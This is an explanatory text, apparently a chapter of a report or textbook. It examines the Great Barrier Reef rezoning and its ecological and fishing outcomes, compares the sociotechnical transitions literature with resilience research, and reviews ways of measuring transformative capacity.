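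On the central reef, no-take zones held fewer sharks than no-entry zones. Both ban fishing, but boats may pass through no-take zones, whereas any boat in a no-entry zone is visibly breaking the law. McCook and colleagues therefore suspect poaching in the no-take zones. *Detecting conservation benefits of marine reserves on remote reefs* reports up to five times the weight of targeted fish in no-take zones as in fished zones, but no difference between no-take and no-entry zones, and no effect of zoning in some southern areas. It also gives poaching as a possible explanation. Since researchers have suspected poaching both when the two zones differed and when they did not, fish counts alone probably cannot establish how much poaching occurs.

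Differences in habitat also make it hard to isolate the effect of closure. The same study found that the amount of branching coral was one of the strongest influences on which fish lived where, so a closed reef may have more fish because it always had better coral. On deep shoals, comparing open and closed areas can underestimate the benefit of closure. Fishers told planners which shoals they wanted to keep fishing, and many of those stayed open because they had the most fish.

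### Whether closed reefs help the others

Adult coral trout rarely move between reefs, so few of the extra fish on no-take reefs reach fished reefs. Any benefit to fished reefs therefore has to come mainly from drifting larvae. More than 90 percent of fished reefs are within 22 kilometers of a no-take reef, close enough for larvae to arrive.

As a rough calculation, suppose 32 percent of the reef area is closed and closed reefs hold twice as many fish per hectare as open ones. If an open reef has a density of 1, the average density is 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 2 = 1.32, and closed reefs hold 0.64 / 1.32, or nearly half, of all the fish. If every fish produces the same number of larvae, closed reefs also produce nearly half of the larvae. Larger fish produce more, so the true share could be higher. Hugo Harrison and colleagues tested the idea in 2012 around the Keppel Islands by matching the DNA of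 young fish to that of adults in the reserves. The reserves covered 28 percent of the local reef area and produced about half of the young fish that settled within 30 kilometers.

The calculation assumes that the boats that left the closed reefs did not deplete the open ones. *Detecting conservation benefits* found signs that such depletion sometimes occurs. Fish stocks fell on open reefs near the larger no-take zones, where people apparently fish along the boundary. A more recent modeling study, *Protection of coral reef fish delivers ecosystem-critical biocontrol of coral-eating starfish*, found that rules that move fishing without reducing it tend to harm fish stocks across the whole reef. If that is right, buying out fishing licenses after 2004 may have mattered as much as drawing the zones.

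### Starfish and coral

The most important claim for corals is that reefs closed to fishing have fewer outbreaks of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral. Surveys of reefs in the middle of the continental shelf from 1994 to 2004 found outbreaks 3.75 times as often on open reefs as on closed ones, and the closed reefs had more coral left afterward.

These surveys also predate the rezoning, and there were few closed reefs to compare. Nobody knew why closure would help, because the fish people catch there are not thought to be major predators of adult starfish. One guess is that more trout means fewer small fish, so more of the invertebrates those small fish eat would survive to prey on young starfish. There is little direct evidence for this chain of effects.

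The modeling study supports a link between fish protection and starfish control, but suggests that further closures would add little. In its simulations, closing 40 or 60 percent of reefs from 2026 instead of 30 percent, with the same total catch, reduced outbreaks and raised coral cover only slightly. Even ending fishing altogether greatly increased fish populations but did not change outbreaks or coral cover very much.

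### What the closures cost fishers

Recreational fishers were among the most vocal opponents of the no-take zones. Surveys on the Capricorn Coast, in the south, suggest that some of their catch rates fell in 2004 and largely recovered the next year. Recreational boat registrations show no effect from the rezoning. Commercial fishers had more at stake, since a family might have worked the same reefs for decades and borrowed against a boat suited to those reefs.

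Before the rezoning, officials estimated that fisheries would lose about A$14 million a year in the value of their catch, and the industry's own estimates went as high as A$23 million. By July 2009 the government had spent A$211 million on compensation. This one-off compensation equals about 15 years of the officially estimated annual loss, although some of it went to related businesses and fishing communities. CPD (2012), an Australian think tank, gives the final figure as A$250 million and says that the package "blew out".

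Politics explains part of the growth. In a government statement reposted by the environmental group Pick-upau, the environment minister, Ian Campbell, announced a 20 percent increase in the grants for restructuring fishing businesses. He credited Queensland members of the governing coalition, who had pressed for fairer treatment of fishermen. The Authority had used a tight timetable to secure the closures, and much of the bargaining over their price took place afterward.

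McCook and colleagues judge the rezoning an excellent investment, partly because the reef brings in about A$5.5 billion a year, nearly all from tourism. But tourists visited before 2004 as well, so the benefit of the rezoning is only the income that would have been lost without it, which nobody has measured. McCook and two co-authors also worked for the Authority whose plan they assessed.

### How well the new governance has lasted

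The zones have been in force for more than twenty years and have outlasted the governments that made them. Protection has increased in some respects. The 2004 plan allowed large gill nets in 62 percent of the park, but the state is now phasing gill nets out, and the Queensland Department of Agriculture and Fisheries has offered payments to fishers.

A no-take zone can become less effective even if its legal boundaries stay the same. As the fish inside become larger and more numerous, poaching becomes more tempting, so cutting patrols would undo much of the zone's benefit.

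Tiffany Morrison looked for this kind of erosion in a 2017 study of the reef's governance since 1975. By 2011, a dense set of agencies and agreements dealt with threats from the sea, the land and the wider world. From 2005 onward, however, Morrison counted at least ten types of change in how this system worked, from gradual drift to deliberate attempts to alter its purpose. Its structure looked as solid as before, so its loss of effectiveness was harder to see. A Senate inquiry also took evidence on the Authority's resources and independence, which is covered in the Parliament of Australia's chapter *Governance and management arrangements*.

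Olsson and colleagues finished their research within a few years of the rezoning, too early to see any of this, so their account covers little of the third phase of transformation.

Much of what harms the reef also starts outside the park. *Ecosystem health of the Great Barrier Reef* judges the management of polluted runoff and climate change "clearly inadequate". Queensland and individual landholders control farming on the coast, and marine zoning cannot stop sediment from entering rivers.

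### Bleaching and the reef in 2026

Corals bleach when water stays too warm for too long. They expel the algae that live in their tissues and supply most of their energy, and the corals die if the heat lasts. Scientists measure the stress in *degree heating weeks*, which combine how far and how long the water exceeds its usual summer maximum. Five weeks at 2 degrees above that maximum equal 10 degree heating weeks.

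The Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS) has monitored the reef for 40 years. In a media release, AIMS (2026) counts six mass bleaching events between 2016 and 2025, whereas such events were exceptionally rare before the 1990s. The 2024 event caused the largest one-year decline in coral ever measured in two of the reef's three regions, according to *Late summer monsoon leads to 'signs of recovery' in Great Barrier Reef*, an article by AIMS scientists published by Good Good Good.

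The reef has since partly recovered. AIMS's *Annual Summary Report of Coral Reef Condition 2025/26* (2026) gives the share of reef surface covered by living hard coral across 121 surveyed reefs.

| Region | Long-term average | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 27.0% | 30.0% | 35.1% |
| Central | 20.0% | 28.6% | 31.6% |
| Southern | 29.3% | 26.9% | 26.4% |

The changes in the central and southern regions are within the margin of error. Still, two of the three regions have more coral than their long-term average, contrary to the common picture of a dead reef. Monsoon clouds helped by cooling the water late in the summer of 2025–26. Bleaching was mostly light, although widespread enough in the north for officials to declare a regional event. AIMS finished most of its northern surveys before a category 5 cyclone crossed the region in March, so the northern figure may be too favorable.

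Coral cover can also recover while the reef becomes more fragile. *Acropora*, a group of corals that grow fast and bleach easily, suffered most in the 2024 heat. If they account for most of the regrowth, cover rises quickly after each heatwave and falls quickly in the next.

The frequency of heatwaves matters more than the severity of any one of them. A reef that loses a quarter of its coral and regrows by 10 percent a year needs about three years to recover. Six mass bleaching events in ten years leave less than two years between them on average. These events do not all affect the same reefs, which is one reason so much coral remains.

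The law requires the Authority to publish an assessment of the reef's outlook every five years. It rated the long-term outlook as poor in 2014 and very poor in 2019, and in 2024 it still expected the reef to deteriorate, mainly because of climate change. Country News' *Coral returns to Great Barrier Reef but risks remain* (2026) reports that in July 2026 UNESCO's World Heritage Committee stopped short of listing the reef as "in danger", citing efforts to protect it.

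### A changed authority and a warming sea

Zoning controls what people may do in a particular place, but heat reaches the reef from the atmosphere and the surrounding ocean, and the emissions that cause it come from all over the world. The Authority can ban trawlers from a bioregion, but it cannot regulate power stations, even those in Queensland. The conservation groups AMCS and WWF (2026) accuse the Queensland government, which helps manage the reef, of backsliding on its climate commitments.

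Zoning can help reefs withstand warming only by helping them recover between heatwaves, for instance by keeping starfish numbers down, and this works only while the intervals are long enough. Similarly, flushing a lake faster keeps the water clear for longer, but it still turns murky if farms upstream release more phosphorus every year. AIMS also says that the future of the corals depends on both limiting warming and preserving their capacity to recover. Beyond some level of heat, the reef would presumably reach a hard limit to adaptation.

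Olsson and colleagues call the rezoning a transformation of governance, because the Authority went from protecting selected reefs to managing a whole seascape. It was less radical legally, because the same agency made much greater use of powers it already had under the same 1975 law.

The reef itself has not transformed by the 2004 criterion, since the same variables still describe it: coral, fish, starfish and visitors. Moore and colleagues' test, which requires changes in rules, ecosystem and feedbacks, gives a mixed result. The rezoning arguably passes for coral trout. The rules changed on closed reefs, the fish increased, and good fishing no longer attracts boats that fish the stock down again, apart from poachers. The rezoning fails for coral, because temperature increasingly decides the outcome and coral death does not reduce the emissions that drive warming, so there is no local feedback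 to alter.

The rezoning was therefore a large and successful adaptation to fishing pressure by an agency that had changed how it worked. Transforming the social-ecological system would mean planning for a reef with different corals, and for coastal towns that can no longer rely on the old reef to attract tourists.

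## Sociotechnical transitions compared with social-ecological transformation

Much of the carbon dioxide that warms the Great Barrier Reef comes from power stations, ships and cars. Researchers in a separate field study *sociotechnical transitions*, which are major changes in how a society meets a need such as transport or electricity. These transitions involve new habits, firms, laws and infrastructure as well as new machines.

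### Niches, regimes and landscapes

The field's dominant theory is the *multi-level perspective*, which explains transitions by how developments at three levels combine. *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes* (Geels, 2001) describes the levels as analytical tools, not as things that exist in the world.

- A *niche* is a small, protected area of use where people can develop a novelty that would lose in open competition. Protection may come from a subsidy, or from users who badly want one thing the novelty does well.
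- The *sociotechnical regime* consists of the established rules, technologies, firms and habits of a sector. Sunk investments, engineers' routines and favorable regulations all keep it stable.
- The *sociotechnical landscape* is the wider setting, which nobody in the sector can change in the short run. It includes slow trends such as urbanization and sudden shocks such as wars.

"Regime" and "landscape" have other meanings in resilience research. "Regime" often means a basin. A stability landscape describes the system itself, whereas a sociotechnical landscape consists of outside conditions that put pressure on the system. For example, a war that doubles the price of oil changes the sociotechnical landscape, but it could push a fishing port across a threshold without changing the port's stability landscape.

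### From sail to steam

Britain's change from sailing ships to steamships is the standard example of a sociotechnical transition. Geels and Schot (2007) summarize it in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*. In the 1850s shipbuilders were still improving sailing ships, and steam was mostly confined to inland waterways and harbor tugs. Since 1838, however, the government had paid for mail steamers, which cost more than sailing ships but were faster and arrived on time. The mail contracts supported a group of shipbuilders who learned to work with engines and iron.

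Freight was a harder market for steamships because coal took up cargo space. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890*, a steamship built in 1855 would have filled about 40 percent of its cargo space with coal to cross the Atlantic. Passengers were a better market. The Irish famine and the revolutions of 1848 sent large numbers of Europeans to America, just as screw propellers, iron hulls and more efficient engines were improving steamships.

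The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and gave steamships a much shorter route to India and China, which sailing ships could not use. Between 1870 and 1890 steam replaced sail. Ports grew to take the bigger ships, and a worldwide network of coal depots developed. Builders of sailing ships competed for a while by adding masts and enlarging hulls, but they could not switch to iron and steam.

*Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes* (2002), the journal version of Geels's paper, finds three mechanisms in the shift from sail to steam. Steam moved from one small market to the next, began partly as an addition to sailing ships, and grew along with the market for ocean travel. Sailing ships also carried coal for steamers. *The collier problem* quotes a claim that the P&O shipping line needed 170 sailing ships to supply its 50 steamers.

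This was a complete transition by the theory's standards, but it also replaced wind with coal. The theory's three levels provide no way to count that change as a loss.

### Timing and the four pathways

A strong shock does not always lead to a new technology. Geels and Schot propose four transition pathways and argue that the result depends on whether innovations are ready when pressure arrives, and on whether they compete with the existing technology or can be added to it.

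| Pathway | Pressure from the landscape | State of the novelties | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Moderate | Not ready | Established organizations change course and survive | Dutch cities go from cesspools to sewers |
| De-alignment and re-alignment | Large, sudden and from several directions | Not ready | The regime breaks up, novelties compete, and one eventually wins | Americans go from carriages to cars |
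| Technological substitution | Strong | Ready | Newcomers replace established firms | British shipping goes from sail to steam |
| Reconfiguration | Present, but not the main cause | Ready as parts that fit the old system | Parts adopted to solve small problems end up changing the whole design | American factories go to mass production |

Geels and Schot call the first and mildest of their four pathways "transformation." This term can also confuse readers of both literatures, because the pathway is closer to what resilience researchers call adaptability.

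They suggest four signs that a novelty is ready: designers have settled on a dominant design, powerful organizations support it, its price and performance are improving and people expect further improvement, and its niches together make up more than 5 percent of the market. If pressure comes before then, the window of opportunity may close unused. This resembles the advice to prepare an alternative before a crisis, but it adds signs that a planner could check.

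The early American car market shows why readiness matters. In 1900 Americans bought 1,575 electric cars, 1,681 steam cars and 936 gasoline cars. Five years later gasoline cars made up 86 percent of sales, largely because people enjoyed touring the countryside in them. A government that had tried to pick the winning technology in 1900 would probably have picked the wrong one.

The history of Dutch sewers shows that pressure leads to change only when somebody acts on it. In the 1850s doctors found a correlation between infectious disease and filth from overflowing cesspools, but city governments did little because they wanted to keep taxes low. Pasteur's work on microorganisms, a growing hygiene movement and wider voting rights gradually changed their minds, but The Hague did not build sewers until 1893, and Amsterdam not until 1914.

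Pressure that builds slowly can take a system through several pathways in turn. Firms first adjust, then adopt new parts, and may finally be replaced if the pressure keeps growing. In 2007 Geels and Schot thought climate change might affect transport and energy in this way.

The pathways are better for classifying past transitions than for predicting new ones. Geels and Schot call them ideal types and admit that readiness is partly a matter of opinion. Their examples are mixed. The pathway they illustrate with the shift to cars predicts a long period of uncertainty, but electric trams were a clear winner well before the car, growing from 16 percent of American street railways in 1890 to 97 percent in 1902. All four examples are also transitions that happened, so they have the same selection problem as the case studies of shadow networks.

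### Agency and power

Critics have long complained that this perspective neglects the role of people. In *The governance of sustainable socio-technical transitions*, Smith, Stirling and Berkhout (2005) called it "overly functionalistic" because it makes regimes seem to change when pressures require it, rather than when some actors prevail over others. They classified transitions by how far people coordinate their response and whether the resources come from inside the regime. In their account, membership of the regime affects who has the power to change it.

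Geels and Schot replied that rules exist only because people follow them, so agency is present at every level, and that a chart covering fifty years inevitably leaves out the struggles that a detailed history would include. They also argued that groups with different aims come to coordinate during a transition, and rejected the idea that somebody plans it from the outset. *The enactment of socio-technical transition pathways* (Geels, Kern and colleagues, 2016) later rewrote the four pathways around what people and organizations do, and compared low-carbon electricity in Germany and the United Kingdom.

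Wesche and Hendriks (2026), in *Understanding Sustainability Transitions*, emphasize politics in their account of renewable electricity in Germany. A 1990 law required utilities to buy renewable electricity at 90 percent of the retail price. It passed partly because the government was busy with reunification, and few people expected the law to have much effect. In 1997 the utilities persuaded the government to propose lower payments, but environmentalists, metalworkers, farmers and church groups protested and parliament refused. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens then guaranteed fixed payments for 20 years.

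The renewable share of German electricity grew from 3.6 percent in 1990 to 44.6 percent in 2022. Households, farmers and other newcomers owned most of the early capacity, while the big utilities invested in coal and gas. When the utilities' incomes fell after 2011, the government cut the payments for renewables and later introduced auctions, which suited large companies.

The answer to the critics is still incomplete. Wesche and Hendriks count the 1998 election as a landscape shock, like the Chernobyl accident. But the landscape is supposed to be beyond the influence of people in the sector, and the Greens grew partly out of the same anti-nuclear movement whose members put up early wind turbines. Treating the Greens' election as an outside event leaves out some of the most effective agency in the transition.

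### The two theories side by side

| | Multi-level perspective | Resilience research |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A sector that meets a need, such as electricity | People and the ecosystems they use, usually in one region |
| Source of novelty | Niches, often started by outsiders | Shadow networks, local trials and whatever survives a collapse |
| Role of ecosystems | A source of materials and of outside pressure | Part of the system, with feedbacks and thresholds |
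| Role of crisis | Opens the regime to novelties that are ready | Opens a window, but may also do damage that nobody can reverse |
| Who steers | Firms, governments and movements, in competition | Networks and leaders at several scales |
| What counts as success | A new system replaces the old and becomes normal | A new system absorbs shocks and keeps the ecosystems it needs |

The shift from cattle to wildlife ranching in Zimbabwe's Lowveld fits both the sociotechnical and the social-ecological framework. In the multi-level perspective, the wildlife ranches that began in 1960 were a niche, and drought and lost subsidies were landscape pressures. This explains quite well why ranchers switched when they did, but it makes the drought a purely external event. A resilience researcher would ask whether decades of cattle grazing had left the grassland unable to survive a drought.

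In both theories, how a change is classified depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. Replacing coal with gas is a regime change for someone studying fuels but a change of inputs for someone studying the whole electricity system. Geels and Schot therefore say that analysts must first define their object of study, and Cumming and colleagues said much the same about system identity.

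### Who decides the direction

In 2010, Folke and colleagues drew a sharper contrast between resilience research and *transition management*, a Dutch approach to policy from around 2000. In transition management, a small group of innovators agrees on a long-term vision, works backward to possible routes, starts experiments and revises the plan as results come in. As Folke and colleagues see it, transition management steers toward a set goal, while a resilience approach lets the identity of the new system emerge.

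This exaggerates the difference. Transition managers revise their visions, and Wesche and Hendriks describe some recent work that is openly exploratory, such as a project that helped residents of Rotterdam's Carnisse neighborhood organize themselves. On the social-ecological side, Kristianstad's office fixed its aim before it invited most farmers to take part. Geels and Schot deny that anyone plans a transition from the outset, so on this point they are closer to Folke and colleagues than to the planners.

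Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling raised a more basic objection in a 2010 article on the politics of resilience and transitions. They argued that researchers in both fields must address who governs, whose description of the system counts, and whose idea of sustainability comes first. One resident may see a fishing port as a source of jobs and another as a damaged estuary, so an instruction to keep the system resilient or manage its transition is incomplete unless it specifies whose view it adopts.

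Smith and Stirling seem right that emergence does not avoid the problem, because a future can only emerge if somebody pays for the experiments that lead to it. For example, the head of Shell's Dutch business chaired the task force that advised on the Dutch energy program. An open-ended process with the same chair would probably have favored many of the same options.

### Electric cars and the salt flats

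The theories can also lead to different practical advice. Electric cars cut emissions, especially where electricity is clean, but they increase mining. In 2021 the International Energy Agency estimated that a typical electric car needs about six times the minerals of a conventional one, not counting steel and aluminum. Some of the lithium for their batteries comes from Chile's Atacama salt flat, where companies pump up brine and evaporate it in the sun. Flamingos and Indigenous communities depend on scarce water around the flat's edges, and people dispute how much the pumping affects it.

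An adviser who used the multi-level perspective would concentrate on cars. Electric cars have a dominant design and powerful backers, so the adviser would recommend building chargers, setting an end date for gasoline cars and securing enough lithium. Transition researchers now study how changes in one system affect another, but the adviser would still see the salt flat mainly as a source of lithium.

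A resilience researcher would start from the salt flat and ask how low the lagoons can safely fall, who would notice in time, and who could stop the pumps. They might advise capping the pumping, even if batteries became more expensive, and relying more on buses and smaller cars.

Neither piece of advice is enough on its own. A slower transition would prolong emissions that kill coral across the Pacific, and drilling for oil also damages ecosystems. Recycling, smaller batteries and pumping limits tied to measured water levels would ease the conflict. Where conflict remains, someone has to decide which ecosystem bears the risk, and people living beside the lagoons have much less say than carmakers.

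Per Olsson, Victor Galaz and Wiebren Boonstra (2014) tried to bring the two fields together in *Sustainability transformations*. They defended resilience research against charges that it has little to offer on transformation and underestimates power. They then proposed joint work on social, ecological and technological systems, on patterns of transformation and on agency. For the salt flat, this would mean modelling the battery industry and the lagoons together. That is sensible, but it would make an already large system larger, and people would still have to decide whose losses count for more.

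### Positive tipping points

The idea that most often connects the two fields is now the *positive tipping point*, a level of adoption or cost beyond which a beneficial change drives itself. As manufacturers produce more solar panels, they learn to make them more cheaply, so more people buy them. Wesche and Hendriks report that the average cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by 85 percent between 2010 and 2020. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by Timothy Lenton, concluded that solar and wind power had passed such points worldwide, and that electric cars, batteries and heat pumps had done so in leading markets.

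A strict test is whether growth continues after governments withdraw support. German registrations of battery cars fell by about 27 percent in 2024, after the government ended its purchase bonus, then rose by about 43 percent in 2025, to slightly above the 2023 level. The recovery is encouraging, but European limits on carmakers' emissions tightened in the same year, so growth still depended on policy. In Norway, about 96 percent of new cars were fully electric in 2025, a share reached with the help of decades of tax advantages.

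Rapid adoption of a clean technology doesn't guarantee the decline of a dirty one. The International Energy Agency estimated that world coal use reached a record in 2025, despite the growth of solar and wind. This is one reason transition researchers have become more interested in deliberate phase-outs.

Shallow changes tend to spread fastest. Wesche and Hendriks find that solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars are accelerating because they need no overhaul of existing systems, while car sharing, agroecology and whole-house retrofits remain small. For example, a commuter who buys an electric car can still live in the same suburb and drive on the same road. They suggest studying when such replacements set off larger changes, as when solar and wind power lead grid operators to add storage and pay customers to shift their demand.

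## Measuring transformative capacity

Research on measurement, cities and development usually calls transformability *transformative capacity*. This ability of a region to become a different kind of region cannot be measured directly, because it can be observed only when people use it. If a valley has grown wheat for eighty years, its people may be unable to change or may never have had a reason to, and the harvest records would look the same either way. Researchers therefore measure things they believe make transformation possible, such as trust or varied skills, and the scores are accurate only to the extent that this belief is correct.

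### The attributes behind the indicators

Walker and colleagues introduced their list of attributes in 2004 with the words "we speculate". They saw the same attributes in Joseph Stiglitz's comparison of economic upheavals in Russia and Southeast Asia, but conceded that Stiglitz had not identified them. Folke and colleagues presented a similar list more confidently in 2010.

| Attribute | List | Does it also promote adaptability? |
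|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, varied natural and built capital | 2004 | Yes |
| Varied education, expertise and occupations | 2004 | Perhaps, but emphasized for transforming |
| Trust, and strong and varied institutions | 2004 | Perhaps, but emphasized for transforming |
| Fast and varied communication between scales and with other regions | 2004 | Perhaps, but emphasized for transforming |
| High levels of every form of capital | 2010 | Probably, as part of general resilience |
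| Diverse landscapes, institutions, groups and networks | 2010 | Probably, as part of general resilience |
| Places to learn together, and collective action | 2010 | Probably, as part of general resilience |
| Support from higher levels of government | 2010 | Probably, as part of general resilience |

This overlap makes transformative capacity hard to measure. A district with rich soil, good schools and active associations scores well on almost every indicator, whether its people would use these things to transform the district or to keep it as it is.

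### The main instruments

In 2016, the urban researcher Marc Wolfram published an influential framework that divides a city's transformative capacity into ten components. Three concern who acts: inclusive governance, leadership, and communities that can act for themselves. Five concern how a city develops, from understanding its present condition to learning from its experiments. The last two concern whether people build capacity at several levels of society (individuals, groups, organizations) and at several levels of government.

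In development aid, a 2012 scheme by Christophe Béné and colleagues matches three capacities to the size of a shock. *Absorptive capacity* lets a household get through a shock without changing how it lives, for example by spending its savings after a poor harvest. *Adaptive capacity* lets it make incremental changes, such as planting a hardier crop. People need *transformative capacity* when the shock is too large for either response and they have to change the system itself.

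Aid researchers have since built household indices on this scheme. The transformative index typically covers access to markets, schools, clinics and safety nets, the quality of local government, and women's role in decisions. Other researchers apply the scheme qualitatively. For *Transformative capacity to build an adaptive society resilience during crisis*, Komarawati, Nurdin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people involved in an Indonesian program that pays poor families if they use health services, keep their children in school and attend monthly meetings. The researchers credit the program with changing how recipients think about poverty and helping them through the pandemic.

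Katharina Hölscher and Niki Frantzeskaki focus on governance and distinguish four capacities. *Stewarding* means protecting a city from disturbances and helping it recover. *Unlocking* means dismantling whatever keeps an unsustainable system in place, such as a subsidy. *Transforming* means creating alternatives and making them normal, and *orchestrating* means coordinating the many people involved. The lists of 2004 and 2010 don't include unlocking or anything else about ending the old system.

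Resilience assessment guides take users through a process instead of giving them a list to score. One is RAPTA (Resilience, Adaptation Pathways and Transformation Assessment), which Australia's national science agency developed for the Global Environment Facility, an international fund. Using it, project teams and local people describe their system, look for thresholds, and decide whether the system needs to adapt or transform.

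*Social–ecological transformations towards sustainability in drylands* (Bargués-Tobella, Knutsson and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent framework, developed in Karamoja, a herding region on the border of Kenya and Uganda. Participants first define the problems of the present system, including the loop in which degraded land makes people poorer and poverty leads to worse land management. They then describe the system they want. Finally, they look for ways to reach it, considering how parts of the system depend on each other, which political and economic structures block change, and what people can do at the grassroots level. Bargués-Tobella and colleagues call the framework an entry point rather than a prescriptive model.

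| Instrument | Who judges | How they combine the results | Intended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfram's components | Researchers or project teams | They mark items present or absent, usually without a total | Work on the missing components |
| Household indices | Households answer a survey and analysts calculate | A weighted sum, often from factor analysis | Direct aid to the weak capacities |
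| Governance capacities | Researchers, from documents and interviews | A written profile of the four capacities | Strengthen the weak ones |
| RAPTA | Project teams and local people | Discussion, without a total score | Choose and order actions |
| Drylands framework | Researchers and local people, including marginalized groups | Discussion, without a total score | Restore land, reform governance or strengthen local groups |

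### Wolfram's components in 400 city projects

Castán Broto, Trencher and colleagues (2018), in *Transformative capacity and local action for urban sustainability*, applied Wolfram's framework to 400 "flagship" sustainability projects in 225 cities. Local governments led or took part in all of them. The team divided the framework's ten components into 18 items and searched reports and websites for explicit evidence of each, not counting promises. For example, a project that announced "public involvement" but gave no details of how it happened failed the item on participation.

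| Component | Share of the 400 projects with evidence of each item |
|---|---|
| Inclusive governance | Participation 27%, varied networks 16%, lasting intermediaries 7% |
| Leadership | 12% |
| Empowered communities | Addressing social needs 35%, community autonomy 24% |
| System awareness | Analysis of present conditions 7%, recognition of barriers to change 5% |
| Foresight | Shared production of knowledge 9%, shared radical vision 8%, alternative scenarios 9% |
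| Experiments with disruptive solutions | 6% |
| Embedding innovations | Sharing resources and lessons 10%, making the practice normal 8%, new regulation 8% |
| Reflection and social learning | 1% (3 projects) |
| Work across levels of society | 5% |
| Work across levels of government | 4% |

The counts add up to an average of about 2 of the 18 items met per project. Castán Broto and colleagues conclude that transformative capacity is rare in practice.

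The low scores may partly reflect poor reporting. Project websites seldom describe what staff learned from their mistakes, and Castán Broto and colleagues accept that this may explain why so few projects showed reflection. Reporting may also have raised the scores of housing projects, which performed best. Of these, 86 percent addressed social needs and 71 percent supported community autonomy. Several came from the World Habitat Awards, and people writing about projects for an award have good reason to mention participation and new ideas.

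Items also tended to occur together. Only 48 of the 153 possible pairs had enough positive cases for a valid test, but most of these showed a strong association. The components may reinforce one another, or some projects may simply have fuller documents. Castán Broto and colleagues suggest giving priority to social learning because the three projects that showed it also met most of the other criteria, but three projects are very little evidence.

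A more serious problem is that the study scored single projects, fewer than two per city on average, although Wolfram defined transformative capacity as a property of a whole city. If one project in a city tried out new housing, a second rewrote the building code and a third trained residents, each would score poorly even though the city was doing all three. The study also did not track which cities changed.

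### Which households adapt and which transform

*Social determinants of adaptive and transformative responses to climate change* (Barnes, Wang et al., 2020) examined what people had done in 138 of the 140 households on a Papua New Guinean island where most people depend on reef fishing and the sea is already flooding and eroding the coast. Building a sea wall or changing fishing methods counted as adaptive action. Transformative action meant taking up farming in a community that had lived almost entirely from the sea, or helping to plan the community's long-term response, which might include resettlement.

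The team measured 20 indicators of assets, flexibility, social organization, learning, perceptions of climate impacts, and agency (people's power to influence decisions). They also mapped which households talked to each other, which fish each household caught, and which fish ate which. They used a statistical model to estimate how these factors were related to each type of action. In the table, a positive estimate means households with more of the factor were more likely to have acted, and standard errors are in parentheses.

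| Factor | Adaptive action | Transformative action |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to households that had taken the same type of action | 0.33 (0.11) | 0.25 (0.12) |
| Feeling able to influence how people manage the sea's resources | 1.27 (0.49) | −1.13 (0.58) |
| Catching species that are linked in the food web | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.04 (0.02) |
| Years of schooling | 0.19 (0.10) | Not in the model |
| Having suffered more than others from past climate impacts | 1.39 (0.59) | Not in the model |

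The most important result for measurement is that households that felt influential were more likely to have adapted but less likely to have transformed. This may be because a family with a say over the reef has more to lose by turning to farming. An index that counts influence as a strength would rank households in the wrong order for transformation.

The evidence for this reversal is weak, though. The transformative estimate is 1.95 times its standard error, just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level. Barnes and colleagues used a 10 percent level. Nine of the 25 estimates in their two models, excluding the constants, met this threshold, but two or three would be expected to do so by chance alone.

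The direction of causation is also uncertain. A family that has built a sea wall may feel more influential because of it. Households may copy their contacts, or they may choose contacts who already act as they do. Barnes and colleagues think copying explains at least part of the pattern, because they had data from two dates for part of the network and some contacts had stayed the same.

In *Climate adaptation pathways and the role of social-ecological networks in small-scale fisheries*, Salgueiro-Otero, Barnes and Ojea (2022) asked 404 fishers in Galicia, in northwestern Spain, what they would do if their fishing income fell permanently by 15, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. They classed changing gear or target species as adapting, and adding another livelihood as transforming. About half of the fishers said they would carry on as before after a 15 percent loss. After a 90 percent loss, 62 percent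 said they would leave fishing, 23 percent would adapt and 10 percent would transform.

Galician fishers who talked with others in their own fishing group were more likely to choose to adapt, while those who talked with other groups were more likely to choose to transform or leave. In Papua New Guinea, no measure of a household's connections had a clear effect. The Galician fishers also reported only what they intended to do, such as opening a guesthouse, and may never do it.

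Two of the Galician results conflict with the usual lists of attributes, which include trust (on the 2004 list) and leadership (one of Wolfram's components). Fishers who trusted their own group, or who talked with its informal leaders, tended to choose business as usual. Trust and leadership may still help a community transform once its members want to, but they may just as easily help it stay the same, so a high score for either is hard to interpret.

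### What an average hides

Even good indicators can give a misleading result when combined. Suppose people in two ranching regions want to replace cattle with wildlife. To do so, they must pool their land and secure the right to earn money from wild animals. In this hypothetical example, an assessor scores each region from 0 to 10 on five indicators.

| Item | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings and equipment | 6 | 8 |
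| Variety of skills | 6 | 7 |
| Trust | 6 | 8 |
| Working trials of alternatives | 6 | 7 |
| Authority to change property rights | 6 | 0 |
| **Average** | 6 | 6 |
| **Minimum** | 6 | 0 |

The averages are equal, but Region B cannot make the change, just as the communal farmers of Zimbabwe's Lowveld could not. If an aid agency trained people in Region B and raised its skills score to 10, its average would rise to 6.6 and exceed Region A's, even though its people would be no closer to owning antelope. Under a minimum rule, Region B's score stays at 0 until somebody gains the authority to change property rights.

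The popular compromise of multiplying the scores works less well than it seems to. The geometric mean, here the fifth root of the product of the five scores, also gives Region B zero, but raising the region's authority score from 0 to 1 lifts the mean to 5, close to Region A's 6.

Under a minimum rule, one badly measured item can decide the whole result, and a region with four 10s and a 6 ranks no higher than Region A. The rule also treats every item as essential, although a region short of savings may be able to borrow. It is probably better to treat the few essential conditions, such as legal authority, as separate yes-or-no questions and to report the other scores individually.

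Statistical weighting does not solve this problem. Factor analysis gives weight to items that vary together across households. A property law that applies equally to every household in a region does not vary, so it gets no weight, even if it is the main obstacle to change.

### Different things under one name

Sousa, Santos Cruz and Breda-Vázquez (2023), in *Understanding transformative capacity to boost urban climate adaptation*, reviewed 57 articles and found several competing definitions. Three of the measures they describe have almost nothing in common. Manyena and colleagues score countries on state fragility, quality of governance and perceived corruption. Mehryar and colleagues examine whether decisions are forward-looking, use long-term climate information and involve many groups. Subiyanto and colleagues consider behavior and technology, political structures, and personal beliefs.

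Scores on these measures cannot be compared with one another. Countries with stable, honest governments also score higher on the country measure, but such governments may be just as useful for preserving a system as for replacing it.

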